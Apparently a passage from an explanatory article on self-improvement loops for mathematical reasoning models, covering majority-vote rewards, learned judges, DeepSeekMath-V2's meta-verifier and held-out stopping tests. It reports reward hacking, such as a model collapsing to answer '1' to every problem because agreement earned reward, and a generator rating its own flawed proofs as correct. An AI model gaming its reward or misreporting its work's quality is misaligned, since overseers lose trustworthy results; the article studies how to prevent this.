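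Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the method on three sets of problems at best roughly doubled the model's accuracy on competition problems outside the training data. On two of the training sets, the method did about as well as the same training with known correct answers.

The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy at first rose about as fast as in training with correct answers, but it peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed. The peak was about three-quarters of the accuracy that training with correct answers eventually reached. After 1,200 updates, the model answered every problem with incoherent text followed by the number 1. The reward had jumped as accuracy fell, because solutions that always give the same answer always agree. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO.

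This is over-optimisation, with the added problem that the generator can change the labels. When Shafayat and colleagues generated the labels once with the original model and kept them fixed, training remained stable and reached similar accuracy. Answering 1 to every question no longer earned a high reward. The result suggests that most of the early gain came from teaching the model to give its original majority answers more consistently, since updating the labels added little.

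Training on only the easiest third of DAPO also avoided collapse through three passes over the data. The researchers could pick these problems by how strongly the model's answers agreed with each other, without knowing the correct answers. The reward on these problems soon levelled off at about 0.9, which left little to gain from a shortcut.

### How a shared error becomes a training target

A loop can also reinforce an ordinary mistake without collapsing completely. The earlier model, for example, answers a question with 12 in 40% of samples, 14 in 35% and 16 in 25%. Suppose that 14 is correct, that the model draws enough samples for 12 to win every vote, and that each round of training multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by 1.5.

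| Rounds of training | Answers 12 | Answers 14 | Chance that 32 samples include 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 84% | 10% | 96% |
| 10 | 97% | 1.5% | 38% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 0.03% | 0.8% |

The wrong answer, 12, wins the first vote, so training makes it more common, and it wins the next vote by a larger margin. The average reward equals the share of samples that answer 12, so it rises while accuracy falls. Training also harms later searches. At the start, an external check could have picked out the correct answer from 32 samples, but after 20 rounds the samples almost never contain it. If a faulty method produced the 12, the model may also use that method more often on similar problems. When the most common answer is correct, the same process helps, which explains the early gains.

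A separate evaluator can cause the same problem if it never changes. The evaluator in the opening example accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Training the generator to reproduce the accepted answers raises its accuracy from 30% to the precision ceiling of 66%. If the evaluator's errors were independent in every round, a second round would raise accuracy to 90%.

But suppose the judge always accepts the same fifth of the wrong answers. After one round, these are the only wrong answers left, so the judge's false-positive rate rises from 20% to 100%. A second round lowers accuracy to 63%, because the judge still rejects a tenth of the correct answers. The judge therefore has to learn from the generator's new mistakes, using labels that come from something other than its own verdicts.

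### Training a model to judge its own answers

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used known correct answers to train models to judge their own work. At each step, the model answers a batch of mathematics problems and a program marks the answers. The model then judges a selection of its answers, half right and half wrong, and is rewarded for each correct verdict. Because these answers come from the latest version of the model, it keeps training on the mistakes it currently makes.

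They compared this with ordinary training, which rewards correct answers. In each cell below, the first figure is for a model trained to answer and the second for one trained only to judge. Problem accuracy is an average over six benchmarks, and the judging test used another model's solutions.

| Qwen2.5 model | Accuracy on problems | Tokens per solution | Accuracy as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% / 21.7% | 1,604 / 1,227 | 46.0% / 62.3% |
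| 3 billion | 28.5% / 29.5% | 3,273 / 1,936 | 55.2% / 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% / 38.4% | 4,458 / 1,152 | 68.8% / 69.5% |

Training only to judge produced about the same accuracy on problems as training to answer, with shorter solutions. The advantage in judging almost disappeared in the largest model, so it may not carry over to bigger ones. Training to judge also did worse on some benchmarks, despite the similar averages. On the 2025 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 11.7% after training to judge and 18.1% after training to answer. Alternating between the two kinds of training raised that model's average over the six benchmarks to 40.3%.

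Chen and colleagues used only their smallest model to test selection among answers, adding its verdicts to a majority vote. When the model had been trained to judge, its verdicts raised accuracy from 55.2% to 56.4% on MATH-500 and from 25.8% to 27.2% on a set of olympiad problems. When it had been trained to answer, they lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 54.2% to 53.0%. The direction of these results is encouraging, but each change on MATH-500 amounts to only six problems.

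### DeepSeekMath-V2's judge and the judge of that judge

A program can't grade a written proof by comparing it with a reference answer. For DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems and had experts grade a sample of model-written proofs. They trained the evaluator to match those grades, rewarding it less the further its score was from the expert's.

The judge could still earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. The researchers therefore had experts grade the critiques as well, and trained a "meta-verifier" to check whether the flaws described in a critique were real and justified the score. They multiplied the judge's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average quality of the critiques, as graded by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. Because the same meta-verifier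 helped set the judge's reward, the improvement needs an independent check.

The generator also tended to rate its own proof as correct when it wrote and assessed the proof in one response, even when the separate judge easily found errors. Its new reward gave a weight of 0.76 to the judge's score for the proof and 0.24 to the accuracy and quality of the self-assessment. A worthless proof that the generator rates as perfect gets a reward of 0, while the same proof with an accurate self-assessment gets 0.24. But a flawed proof still gets the full reward if the judge and the generator both rate it as perfect and the meta-verifier accepts the self-assessment.

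As the generator improved, its errors became harder for people to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling:

1. The judge writes several independent critiques of each new proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks every critique that reports a fault, several times over.
3. If enough of the critiques with the lowest score survive a majority vote of these checks, the proof gets that score.
4. If no critique finds a real fault, the proof gets full marks. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

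This automated labelling replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Quality checks found that the labels agreed well with experts, although the researchers give no figure. Repeated reading catches faults that a single reading usually misses. If the judge detects a fault in 5% of readings, the chance that 64 independent readings all miss it is about 4%. But if the judge can't recognise the fault at all, the proof gets full marks, and the next judge is trained to accept proofs like it.

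Some of the evaluation used the final judge, so that part can't reveal such errors. The contest results are more convincing because human experts graded the top-scoring proofs. The model earned a near-perfect Putnam score and, with the same heavy search, solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 of the model's checks. On the other problems, the model typically found real faults in its work. Its verdicts therefore mostly agreed with the experts', though there were few problems.

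Later systems have changed both the judging rule and the source of the labels. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a judge trained with a meta-verifier that compares the judge's critiques with expert verdicts. The system accepts a proof only if it passes all eight readings. If the readings are independent, this rule rejects 90% of flawed proofs that pass 75% of single readings, most of which a majority vote would accept. But it also rejects 34% of correct proofs that pass 95% of single readings. On proofs held out from training, the system scored 82.1 on a version of F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, and substantially outperformed GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead uses Lean, a formal proof checker, to supervise the steps when training judges of ordinary-language proofs.

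*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) lists two other successors. Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, applies a generator, a verifier and a reviser to research-level mathematics. Nemotron-Cascade 2 showed that compact models can approach the best open models at writing proofs.

### What separates loops that improve from loops that drift

In the most direct comparison, the DAPO experiment, Shafayat and colleagues changed only the source of the reward. When the reward was based on correct answers, accuracy kept rising past the point where training on majority votes collapsed. A loop can also be stable without outside information, as it was with the fixed labels, but those labels contain only information from the original model's votes. Game results, reference answers and expert grades can differ from the model's own judgments, so they can correct a mistake that it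 makes every time.

That information must also cover what search currently produces. AlphaZero meets this requirement automatically, because its latest network plays every new game and the rules determine the result. For proofs, developers have to collect the information deliberately, for example by asking experts to grade a random sample of the proofs that the judge accepted, including those it accepted unanimously. If experts graded only the disputed proofs, they would miss the faults that the judge never detects.

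Developers also need a test that the loop never trains on, because the loop's own reward can rise during a collapse. On DAPO, holding out 1% of the problems (about 174) with their correct answers was enough to find a stopping point close to the best one for all the other tests. A set that small can detect a large collapse but not slow drift, because its standard error is about 3.6 points at 35% accuracy with one answer per problem. If developers use the set to choose when to stop, they need a second, untouched set to measure the result, because the chosen version's score on the first set may be partly luck.
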